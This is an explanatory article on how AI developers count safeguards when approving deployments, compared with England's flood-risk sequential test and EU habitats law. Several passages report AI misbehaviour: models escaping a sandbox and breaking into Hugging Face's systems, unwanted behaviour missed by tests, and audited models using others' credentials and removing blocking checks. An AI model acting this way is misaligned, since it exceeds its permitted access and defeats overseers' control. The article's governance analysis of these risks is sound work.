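# Crediting existing safeguards when approving AI deployments: staged approval and sequential tests

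## What does it mean to count a safeguard when approving a deployment?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. It can write software, answer questions in most sciences and carry out long tasks on a computer, and some of these abilities can help people who want to break into a hospital network or make a pathogen. Developers therefore fit safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or size of harm from a model. Examples include a classifier that detects and blocks misuse, vetting of users, monitoring, and a sandbox (a sealed computing environment that limits what the model can reach). Before a release, somebody must judge whether the risk is acceptable. That judgment can depend on whether the safeguards count from the start or only after the decision-maker has ruled out less risky ways of meeting the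 same need.

### What the decision covers, and who takes it

Definitions of "frontier" differ. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foundation models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, sets no fixed threshold for computing power, and includes the agents and robots that developers build on such models. The capability definition is more natural for questions about safeguards, since the need for a safeguard comes from what a model can do and not from how much computing power its training used.

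*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployment" to mean releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. A developer may deploy a model only to its own staff, to a limited set of customers, or to anyone with an account. In all of these cases, the model, the filter and the monitoring stay on machines that the developer controls. A developer may also publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the filter out.

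Internal use is easy to overlook. The California act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes use by the developer's own staff. But it also requires large developers to describe how they review the adequacy of their safeguards before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the most advanced systems are often used internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about public releases.

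A developer can also split the decision through a staged release, giving access in steps and deciding again before each one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three such stages (research in sandboxes, use by employees, use by outsiders), with a safety review before a model moves to the next.

In most cases the developer decides whether to approve a deployment. According to Buhl and colleagues, in industries such as nuclear power and aviation the developer usually writes up why the system is safe enough, an internal or external reviewer checks the argument, and a decision-maker, perhaps a board or a regulator, approves or rejects it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards suffice, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. Safety engineers call whoever makes the final decision the "risk owner", a term *Clear, Compelling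 Arguments* (2026) uses for the party that must either accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

### One hundred attackers and a filter

Suppose a model with no protection could help 100 attackers a year. Its developer adds a filter and claims it stops 95 of them.

The inherent risk of a deployment is its risk estimated as if it had no safeguards, here 100 assisted attackers a year. The residual risk is the estimate that takes the safeguards into account. If *I* is the inherent risk and *e* is the share of it that the safeguard removes, the residual risk is *I*(1 − *e*), here 100 × 0.05 = 5 attackers a year. Crediting a safeguard means lowering the estimated risk in an approval decision because the safeguard exists. A decision-maker who credits this filter therefore uses an estimate of 5 instead of 100.

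Counting attackers per year is a simplification, because risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. An attacker with a pathogen can do more harm than one with a phishing kit. In the California act, the term "catastrophic risk" applies only to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. But the count is enough to show where a number enters a decision.

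The count of 100 attackers can also fall for a reason unrelated to the filter. Suppose 60 of them could get equally good help from a rival's unprotected model. Then the marginal risk of this deployment, the risk it adds to what would exist anyway, is 40 attackers without the filter and 2 with it, if the filter stops the same share of them. Any calculation should show this reduction separately from the filter's, because it covers harm that the developer believes it could not have prevented, rather than harm that it prevents. OpenAI's policy, in passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows for the case in which a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and states that this would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The California act is narrower. It disregards the risk from information only if people can already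 find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a library book, so help from a rival's chatbot would not lower the count.

### Three rules for approval

Under a threshold test, a deployment may go ahead if its residual risk is below a set level. If the limit is 10 assisted attackers a year and the filtered model's figure is 5, the model passes. The filter is counted in this comparison, which is the test's only step. If the figure were 20, the developer would have to either add safeguards and measure again or hold the model back. Ziosi and colleagues describe this loop as standard in risk management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a rule of this type, which bars deployment while residual risk exceeds acceptable levels.

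Deciding where to set the limit is harder. In an example of what a developer might write, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that there is no consensus on an acceptable level of risk.

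A balancing test has no fixed limit on residual risk. The decision-maker weighs that risk against the benefits, and might compare 5 assisted attackers a year with thousands of engineers who use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. They might reject 5 attackers a year for a model that mostly writes jokes but accept 20 for one that defends power grids. A filter affects both risk and benefits, because it stops attackers but also turns away some of the engineers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that safeguards can make a model less useful. A pure threshold test does not account for that loss of usefulness.

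In a sequential test, the decision-maker must rule out lower-risk alternatives, meaning other available ways to meet the same need with less inherent risk, before considering a riskier option. In the example, the developer would first have to ask, ignoring the filter, whether something else would serve its customers. If a smaller model would do the job and could help only 10 attackers a year even without protection, the larger model does not get approval, however good its filter. The decision-maker counts the filter and judges the residual 5 only if no such alternative exists. That judgement still needs its own standard, which may be a limit or a weighing of benefits, so a sequential test is best thought of as a step before one of the other two rules. The English planning rule on building in areas at risk of flooding works this way.

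A sequential test here is simply one whose steps come in a fixed order. It is not the statistical procedure of the same name, in which researchers examine data as it arrives and stop sampling once the evidence is strong enough. It also differs from a staged release, whose steps are successive groups of users.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards, such as the point where a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It applies to the model's abilities before any safeguards are credited, and crossing it does not by itself forbid release. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared. The Greek news site InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg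 Brockman, proposed in late 2026 requiring all firms to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit.

The Frontier Model Forum describes its members as typically using a two-stage system. They first assess the model's capabilities, and if these cross a threshold, they apply safeguards and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. This is a threshold test on residual risk that applies only once the model crosses the capability threshold. Although its steps are ordered, it isn't a sequential test in the sense used here, because neither stage requires anyone to look for a less risky way to meet the need.

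### Existing, working and counting

Disputes about safeguards often run together three questions: whether a safeguard exists, whether it works, and when in the decision it may count.

Documents can establish that a safeguard exists, but testing is needed to show how well it works. OpenAI's policy, for example, calls for a Safeguards Report that matches each identified route to severe harm with the controls meant to block it and covers how effective those controls are. Developers who belong to the Frontier Model Forum test safeguards individually, which helps them find the weak component, and also in combination, which can expose faults that appear only when sound components run together.

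A safeguard can be in place and still fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. OpenAI has since written that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. In a separate case, OpenAI gave a limited group of staff monitored access to a long-running model and saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards before restoring it.

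The approval rule determines when a safeguard may count, however well the safeguard has been tested. A sequential test would exclude a filter from its first step even if the filter had stopped 95 out of 100 attackers in every trial, while a threshold test could count an untested filter at whatever value the decision-maker was willing to give it. Evidence that the filter works can therefore answer someone who doubts that only 5 attackers in 100 would get through, but not someone who asks why the smaller model would not be enough.

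The questions are related in one respect, because doubt about whether safeguards will keep working is a reason to count them late. Ziosi and colleagues describe a hierarchy from general product safety that reflects this doubt. Designers should prefer inherently safe design to guards and protective devices, and prefer those to instructions for the user, on the assumption that protection inherent to the product is most likely to last.

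Developers have begun to set out their answers in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues distinguish forms of argument that treat safeguards differently. A developer may argue that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, in which case no safeguard needs any credit. For a more capable model, it may argue that effective safeguards are in place. The case then depends entirely on the credit it gives those safeguards and holds only while they keep running. Safety cases are still new in AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues also worry that a safety case may create a false sense of safety because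 it cannot rule out unknown risks.

### Why developers test with the safeguards off

To estimate both inherent and residual risk, a developer has to test the model without its safeguards and then with them. The test without safeguards is needed partly because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a test of dangerous biology even if it knows the subject. In seven of the twelve policies METR compared, developers state that they intend to run evaluations in a way that does not underestimate the model's full capabilities. METR also cites OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which a test of the finished product might never have revealed.

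Some routes to harm also bypass the safeguard. A thief who steals the weights gets the model without the filter, so the relevant number for that threat is 100. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, handled this with two scores. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. How tightly OpenAI had to protect the weights depended on the score before safeguards.

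Without also testing the model with the filter off, testers can't tell how much the filter contributes. If they pose as 100 attackers and 5 succeed, the filter may be excellent, or the model may have been little help to the other 95 even without it.

In practice, a figure for inherent risk, meaning risk without safeguards, tends to describe the model without refusals and outer filters but with deeper protections still in place. A developer can switch off a filter and prepare a "helpful-only" version of the model that does not refuse. It cannot easily restore knowledge that it kept out of the training data, though the Frontier Model Forum lists such data filtering as a safeguard too.

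Testing a model without its safeguards carries its own danger, because during the test the residual risk is close to the inherent risk. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face were versions without guardrails, which OpenAI was running to find out what they could do.

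## How does a test that puts lower-risk alternatives first work?

England has long applied a sequential test to building on land that might flood. Local councils decide most applications for permission to build, and developers can appeal to a government inspector. The policy for the test is in the *National Planning Policy Framework*, which contains the government's planning policies for England. The government replaced the Framework on 17 August 2026, and South Woodham Ferrers Town Council's *Planning & Environment Committee Agenda* (2026) reproduces the new text. Separate official guidance, *Flood risk and coastal change*, explains how to carry out the test, and the government revised parts of it in September 2025. According to Bouët's *NPPF August 2026 Changes* (2026), the guidance stays in place until the government rewrites it, but the Framework prevails where the two conflict.

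### From low-risk land to high-risk land

Suppose a builder wants to put 50 homes in a riverside town that has four suitable fields. Field A has a low risk of flooding and field B a medium risk. Fields C and D both have a high risk and lie behind the same flood wall. The builder owns field C and applies to build there.

The planner first looks for a low-risk site. Field A could take the homes, so the application for field C fails the test. If field A were unavailable, the planner would look for medium-risk land and find field B. The planner would compare C with D only if neither A nor B were available.

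Up to this point, the planner must plan as if the wall were not there. The government gives two reasons in *Flood risk and coastal change*. Nobody can be sure there will be money to maintain and eventually replace the wall, and climate change will affect how much protection it gives. Planners normally assume that a home will stand for at least 100 years, which is far further ahead than any public body plans its budget. The government also argues that avoiding risky land is the most effective way to deal with flooding, because it relies least on defences, warnings and flood-resistant buildings.

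The wall can change how a field ranks among others in the same risk band, but it cannot move the field into a lower band. The planner first compares fields C and D as if they had no protection, and may then consider what would happen if water came over the wall or broke through it. The planner would favour D if, for example, deep, fast water would cross C within minutes, while D, further back, would have shallow water some hours later.

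Even then, the planner does not use an estimate of how likely the wall is to fail. The government calls such estimates "unsuitable for planning purposes" because predictions over such long periods are so uncertain. The calculated risk would depend heavily on the estimate. If a wall has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, the probability of at least one failure in 100 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the probability is about 63%. An engineer who inspects the wall today may have no good way to tell which yearly chance will be closer to the truth in the 2090s. In the formula for residual risk, *I*(1 − *e*), the planner ranks sites by *I* and does not need to estimate *e*.

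### Which alternatives count

The test's strictness depends on which sites count as alternatives, since counting any lower-risk site in England would block almost every scheme on risky land, and counting only the applicant's own land would block almost none. Under the guidance, a site is "reasonably available" if its location suits the type of development, it can meet the same need, and it has a reasonable prospect of being developed at the same time as the proposal. The applicant does not have to own it. Two or more smaller sites can together count as an alternative if they would serve the intended market as effectively.

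The planner must also decide how far to look, which depends on whom the development is for. A school has a fairly clear catchment area, while a search for somewhere to build a few houses in a village would not usually extend beyond that village and its immediate neighbours. Where most of the land in a coastal or riverside town is at risk and the community needs new buildings to sustain itself, the government accepts that sites outside the risky areas are unlikely to be reasonable alternatives.

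Councils have had some freedom in setting the search area. Bracknell Forest Council's *Advice Note relating to application of Flood Risk Sequential Test*, written under the previous Framework, starts with the whole borough for schemes of ten or more homes and covers only the immediate settlement for smaller ones. The council also excludes land that already has permission for another use. The 2026 Framework limits the search to the area from which the development's occupiers or users are likely to come. Bouët takes this to mean that councils can no longer insist on a borough-wide search for a village surgery. The new limit might make little difference for a large housing estate, which may draw its buyers from the whole borough.

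Applicants have a reason to describe the need narrowly, since a narrow enough description leaves no alternatives. Ricketts, in *Surface water and flood risk*, describes a case in Feniton, Devon, where a housing developer argued that no other site would do because only its scheme would reduce flooding elsewhere in the village. The inspector disagreed, because the proposed water storage was partly meant to protect the new homes and the project was "fundamentally a housing scheme". Other housing sites therefore counted as alternatives, and the proposal failed the test.

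### The exception test

If no safer site is available, the planner asks whether the proposed use is acceptable on land with that level of risk. Homes are classed as "more vulnerable". In Bracknell Forest Council's table of the national rules, homes on medium-risk land need no further special test, though they must still be safe. On most high-risk land, they must pass the government's "exception test". On the functional floodplain, where water has to flow or be stored during floods, the council should refuse them outright.

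To pass the exception test under the 2026 Framework, a developer must show that the development will bring wider benefits to the community that outweigh the flood risk. These might include reusing derelict land or helping to pay for defences that protect existing residents. The developer must also show that the development will be safe for its expected lifetime and will not increase flood risk elsewhere. Where possible, it should reduce flood risk overall.

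This step uses both approval rules from AI deployment, balancing and threshold tests. The developer has to persuade the council that the benefits outweigh the risk, but the homes must also be safe and must not send water into a neighbour's house, however large the benefits are.

The council counts safeguards in full when it judges safety, but doesn't treat them all alike. According to *Flood risk and coastal change*, developers should first arrange the site so that the most vulnerable buildings stand on the safest ground, and then consider raising floors. Next come flood-control measures and flood-resistant construction, with warnings and escape routes to address the remaining risk. The government prefers passive measures, which work without anyone operating them, because they are likely to be more reliable. It does not allow a developer to rely on an emergency plan alone.

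If the homes depend on a flood wall, the developer's assessment should cover who will operate, fund and maintain it, and what would happen if it failed. Residents should be able to enter and leave safely during a river flood with a 1% annual chance, after an allowance for climate change. They should also be able to evacuate before a flood with a 0.1% annual chance.

A developer cannot normally use the exception test to justify a site that failed the sequential test. In the example, the builder could not justify field C by promising raised floors there while field A was available. The guidance lets a developer use the exception test this way only when other planning policies would give a clear reason to refuse the development at every safer location.

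### The surface-water waiver

The government now exempts one group of sites from the search for alternatives because of their safeguards, namely sites at risk only from surface water. Surface water is rain that collects on the ground or runs across it before reaching a river or drain.

In 2022 the government extended the sequential test expressly to this kind of flooding. Under the guidance at that time, developers still had to satisfy the test even if they could show that a development would be safe for its lifetime. Ricketts, a planning solicitor, objected that developers should not have to look for other land when they could deal with the water in the ordinary design of the site. He wanted the government to limit the test to flooding from rivers and the sea.

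The government made part of this change in September 2025. Its revised guidance dropped the sentence about developments that could be made safe, and waived the test where a site-specific assessment clearly shows that layout, design and mitigation would keep people safe from surface water flooding, now and in the future, without increasing flood risk elsewhere. In August 2026 ministers added the waiver to the Framework for sites with no other source of flood risk.

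For these sites, the sequential test has in effect become a threshold test. The developer shows that the residual risk is low enough, and nobody asks whether a drier site was available. In return, the developer needs better evidence about the safeguards. Bouët, whose consultancy sells such assessments, advises developers to model the depth, speed and route of the water across the site, set floors above the predicted level, and calculate whether the scheme would push water onto neighbouring land.

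The Town and Country Planning Association, a charity, criticised the change in TCPA (2026) as removing surface water from the sequential test. The housing ministry replied in MHCLG's *Government response to the proposed reforms to the National Planning Policy Framework* (2026) that surface water was "not exempt from the sequential test altogether", because the waiver depends on the assessment. Of the 665 people and organisations who answered the ministry's question about its changes to the test, just over half supported them at least partly and about a quarter opposed them. Bouët reports that seventeen insurance and flood bodies, including the insurer Aviva, formally opposed the waiver.

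The government's reasons for ignoring flood walls apply less strongly to some of the measures that the waiver credits. Once a builder has raised the ground under a house, nobody has to find money each year to keep it raised. Drains, however, can block or fall into disrepair. Climate change makes future rainfall uncertain, whatever the safeguard. The waiver is therefore easier to defend for a site that relies on raised floors than for one that relies on a pump, but it does not formally distinguish between them.

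### Whether failing the test is fatal

The courts treat the rule as less rigid than a series of gates. In February 2026, Baroness McIntosh of Pickering told the House of Lords that the High Court had recently "overturned" the sequential test in a case brought by Gladman Developments (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 26th February 2026*, 2026), but the judgment was narrower than she suggested.

Gladman wanted to build up to 644 homes. Vekaria's *Development, flood risk and planning judgment* explains that nearly all of the site had a low risk of flooding and a very small part had a medium or high risk. Gladman had not carried out a sequential test. The inspector accepted that the scheme posed no unacceptable flood risk, would reduce flooding downstream and would provide badly needed housing. Neither the Environment Agency, the national body responsible for flood risk, nor the local flood authority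 objected. The inspector still dismissed the appeal, treating the missing test as an overriding reason for refusal.

The High Court held that this was a legal error. Planning law requires decision-makers to weigh all relevant considerations, and national policy is one of them even when its wording is mandatory. The inspector could have refused permission, but had to explain why the missing test outweighed the benefits in that case.

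Simons (2025), in *Floods, puddles and “strong” refusals*, notes that Mr Justice Holgate's ruling on two earlier schemes had already treated failure of the sequential test as something to weigh. The schemes were for 75 homes on high-risk land in North Somerset and 310 homes in Hertsmere on a site with several kinds of flood risk (TCPA, *Recent planning appeals and the sequential test*, 2025). Inspectors had dismissed both developers' appeals. Failing the test can therefore still lead to refusal, and Bracknell Forest Council warns applicants that it is likely to refuse permission if they do not show that they have passed.

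By contrast, two appeals in the summer of 2025 succeeded, partly because of the schemes' safeguards. At Faversham in Kent, a developer had not carried out a sequential test for flooding from the sea, but proposed raising the land to put all the buildings about 300 millimetres above the design flood level. The inspector found that skipping the test had caused "no real world harm" and allowed the appeal. At Feniton, where the scheme had failed the test, the inspector gave the failure less weight because the development could be made safe and would probably reduce flooding elsewhere. Ricketts welcomed the pragmatism in both cases but warned developers not to assume that every decision-maker would share it.

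Under these decisions, a safeguard that does not count in the search for alternatives can count later, when an inspector decides how much the failure of that search matters. This matters for anyone who wants to borrow the rule, because if inspectors regularly excuse failures when the safeguards are good, the sequential test works more like a balancing test that gives extra weight to caution.

The August 2026 Framework does not settle how much weight failing the sequential test should have. Bouët notes that the new policies tell councils to refuse unsafe schemes, whereas the old ones told them to allow only safe ones, and he expects river and coastal sites to get less latitude. But that wording is in the policies on safety and incompatible uses. The sequential test policy tells developers that schemes "should not be located" on risky land if safer sites are reasonably available. Because the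 *Gladman* ruling rests on the statutory duty to weigh all relevant considerations, firmer wording in national policy should not by itself make refusal automatic.

### A different order in EU habitats law

Under European law on protected wildlife sites, authorities also ignore safeguards at first, but they look for alternatives near the end. In the leading case, *People Over Wind* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a cable that would connect an Irish wind farm to the electricity grid. The work could have washed sediment into rivers where a rare pearl mussel lived. Consultants advised that the project did not need a full assessment of its effects on the protected site, partly because the developer planned measures to protect the water.

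The court ruled that an authority may not take such measures into account at the screening stage, when it decides whether a full assessment is needed. Otherwise a developer could avoid the assessment by promising safeguards that nobody had examined properly. The authority can consider the measures in the full assessment, where it can approve the project only if it is certain that the project will not harm the integrity of the site.

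Article 6(4) of the Habitats Directive applies if the project cannot meet that standard. The authority must then establish that there are no alternative solutions. It must also find imperative reasons of overriding public interest for going ahead, and the state must compensate for the damage, for instance by creating habitat elsewhere.

A wind farm with fully effective safeguards would therefore pass without a check for alternative sites, whereas the flood rule requires that check even for homes behind a sound flood wall. England's general planning policy on biodiversity is closer to the flood rule. In the text that South Woodham Ferrers Town Council reproduces, developers should avoid significant harm, including by choosing another site, before turning to mitigation, and should offer compensation only as a last resort.

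The Frontier Model Forum's two-stage system for AI, which leaves safeguards out of its first stage only, looks more like the beginning of the habitats procedure. It lacks a rule like Article 6(4) requiring a developer whose safeguards fell short to show that there was no other solution.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The government's main reason for ignoring flood walls also applies to AI safeguards. A misuse classifier needs staff, computing power, and updates as people find ways around it. A developer that is short of money or losing customers may spend less on it, and approving a deployment today cannot guarantee that the classifier will be funded next year.

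AI developers can also deal with unknown failure rates the way the planners do. A planner who cannot say how likely a wall is to break can still ask how deep the water would be if it did. A developer who cannot estimate the chance that someone will get past its filter can test the model with the filter switched off to see what that person could then do with the model.

The Environment Agency's flood map lets a council and a developer compare sites before anyone applies to build. Bouët notes that an update to the map in May 2026 brought some land that had seemed clear into a risk area, but the sites themselves don't move, so the council can still compare them on the same basis. AI has no equivalent map. What a model can do may change when someone gives it new tools or trains it further, and a safer model that does not exist today may be available in six months. It is also less obvious what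 would count as another "site" for the same need.

Attackers change too. Unlike a river pushing against a wall, people who want to misuse a model look for weaknesses and can share what they find. A filter that stopped 95 out of 100 attackers last month may stop far fewer this month, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting it.

That case is also weaker when a developer can change a deployment quickly. Planners have to think about the next century because houses are hard to move. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can repair a filter or withdraw access within days, so long-term funding matters less, provided the developer notices the problem in time. But it cannot recall the weights once it has published them, so approving their release is more like giving permission to build a house.

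Refusal also has different effects. If a council refuses permission for homes on field C, nobody will be living there when it floods, but if an AI developer withholds a model, some attackers may get the same help from a rival's, so the refusal prevents only the marginal risk. Flooding also mainly threatens the people who live in or use the new buildings, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. The closest planning equivalent is the rule that a development must not increase flood risk elsewhere. Under the exception test, a property developer must meet that requirement however much the development would benefit the community.

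## How do AI developers count safeguards in their own approval rules?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave safeguards out when they measure what a model can do, then count them when they decide whether to release it. Meta includes safeguards in its risk grades. None of the four has a rule like England's flood test, which would require them to show that a less dangerous model would not meet the same need. Their rules differ mainly in how good the safeguards must be and in whether benefits can justify the remaining risk. The developers wrote these rules themselves and can change them, so each rule should be cited with its date.

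### OpenAI's first framework, with grades before and after safeguards

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes a hierarchy with the board at the top. A Preparedness Team evaluated models for four categories of risk, and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the team's work. The chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms.

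OpenAI graded models in each category as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. Release depended on the grade after safeguards, so a model that started at "high" could qualify if its safeguards brought it down to "medium". English planners, by contrast, never lower a field's flood-risk grade because of a flood wall. OpenAI's limit for development was looser than its limit for release, allowing it to keep working on a model that was still "high" with safeguards, but not on one that was still "critical".

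The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the low and medium grades, which OpenAI says were not involved in running the framework. The remaining grades, "High" and "Critical", now describe only what a model can do. Good safeguards can make a High model acceptable to release, but they don't change its grade.

### The "sufficiently minimize" standard

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger. For example, it could give a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert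 develop a novel pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

OpenAI starts by running automated tests with pass marks set in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to draw them out. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study.

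If the model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible ways in which the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and identifies safeguards for each, which may already exist or need to be built. It chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level the safeguard must reach. The framework gives no figures for these levels, but the filter that stops 95 of 100 attackers would pass if the required level were 90 and fail if it were 99.

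The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the residual risk and any notable weaknesses in the evidence. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's capability, the threat, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other developers' models.

That list does not include benefits, so this is a threshold test in form. But OpenAI does not say how small a risk has to be to count as sufficiently minimized. A group without a stated limit could be more lenient with a model it thinks is valuable, and outsiders would have trouble telling.

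OpenAI also takes a broad view of what can count as a safeguard. For malicious users, it may argue that the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it, that monitoring will catch these users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. To rule out harm by the model itself, OpenAI may point to human and AI oversight or to limits on what the model can reach, or it may argue that the model reliably applies human values or follows instructions. This last argument relies on traits of the model itself, which makes the line between inherent and residual risk harder to draw, because a developer can't switch off a model's values to see what they were preventing, as it can with a filter.

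The requirements for a High grade depend on the danger. For biology, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. For cyberattacks, it must also guard against misbehaviour by the model before its own staff use the model at large scale. For AI research, a High grade requires only security against theft.

OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to disregarding existing safeguards at the Critical level, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A filter that was adequate for a High model is not enough to let development of a Critical one continue. However, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the framework does not require a search for another model.

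If the safeguards of a High model fall short, the advisory group can recommend better ones or "alternative deployment conditions", such as a smaller group of customers. OpenAI therefore considers alternatives only after it has counted the safeguards and judged them insufficient. The group also aims to recommend changes that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favors adjusting the plan over replacing it.

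OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice. Outside experts may test the model or its safeguards if OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it.

### When an old safeguard removes the need for a review

Existing safeguards can also determine whether OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to a new deployment. It applies only if the deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address, so a new model may not need a new report. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few additional safeguards or stress tests.

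That saves work when the new model is a small update. But it resembles what the Court of Justice rejected in *People Over Wind*, where a developer would have avoided a full assessment of its project because of its protective measures. OpenAI is in a stronger position than that developer because it has already examined its safeguards, though with a different model. If the new model can give an attacker more complete instructions in a single answer, each failure of the old filter does more harm, even if the filter fails no more often.

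The framework addresses part of this problem. OpenAI must reassess a deployment if it changes the conditions so much that the old report no longer reasonably applies, for example by releasing the weights or letting customers train the model further. It must also reassess smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies, which provides a way to question whether the old evidence still fits. OpenAI has also committed to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

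### Safety margins in the 2026 framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI said that its older framework remains the foundation of its internal practice, and that the new one applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. The new framework covers weapons and cyberattacks and adds two more kinds of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also sets a lower threshold for harm, similar to the one in the California act.

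OpenAI's new framework has three tiers of capability for most risks. To decide whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, OpenAI considers the tier, the scale and probability of harm, and whether the safeguards are sufficient for that level of risk. It then allows for "appropriate safety margins". If the risk is still acceptable, OpenAI may approve further development, internal use and release. It must record why it finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning.

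Recording those changes is useful because developers can credit a safeguard only under the conditions in which somebody tested it. If OpenAI approved a model on the assumption that attackers had no reliable way past its filter, staff would know to reopen the decision when someone published a method for getting past it.

The framework gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk or for the margin. As an example of a margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This margin applies to the model's capabilities, so it brings in stronger safeguards sooner but doesn't reduce the credit they receive. With a margin on the filter itself, OpenAI might assume that a filter that stopped 95 of 100 attackers in tests would stop only 80 in use. The estimate of residual risk would then rise from 5 assisted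 attackers a year to 20, and a deployment with a limit of 10 would fail. The framework neither requires nor rules out a margin of this kind.

OpenAI treats harmful manipulation differently. It considers tests before release less useful than measures such as monitoring after release, because many of the risks come from things like influence campaigns. Under this approach, OpenAI would have to approve a model partly on the basis of a safeguard that it can only confirm works once people are using the model.

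### Research, internal use and release

OpenAI's November 2026 account of its staged process explains which protections matter most at each step, which neither framework makes clear. OpenAI relies on containment during research, on close monitoring and tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during internal use, and on protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access. A safety review precedes each new stage, after which the Safety Advisory Group may, but need not, examine the decision too.

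ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese summary of the account, describes the barriers in more detail. OpenAI has cut off its training environments for frontier models from the live internet. It runs the models with limited permissions in sandboxes and virtual machines, behind further network boundaries. It has built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. Because OpenAI put this control in the systems that run the models, individual research teams do not have to build their own.

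At the next stage, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, code, internal infrastructure and their Slack messages. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's alignment, system-wide protections and real-time monitoring to stop it from evading restrictions or sending confidential data elsewhere.

The sandbox that justified the research can't do much to justify internal use, because staff have deliberately let the model out of it. OpenAI has to estimate the residual risk again with a different set of safeguards. A single figure for how well "the safeguards" work would hide this change. If the sandbox had cut the risk by 99% in research, that reduction would not automatically apply when an employee gives the model access to a company database.

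OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes decisions based on fixed tests, observation during training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. It acknowledges that safeguards that block a model's actions also limit what staff can learn from observation about how it would act without them. A month of internal use without incidents may mean that the model behaves well or that the safeguards stopped it early. In the formula *I*(1 − *e*), this is evidence about the product, but it leaves *I* and *e* individually uncertain.

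OpenAI tries to get around this by using "auditor" agents, AI systems with large amounts of computing power, to provoke other models into misbehaving. During these audits, models have used other people's credentials to finish a task and removed checks that blocked them. OpenAI can also use the auditors' successful attempts to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain the same behaviour. It plans to make this work a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

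OpenAI also wants decisions to start before the first deployment. In its September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training, it argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

### The Preparedness Framework that has not yet appeared

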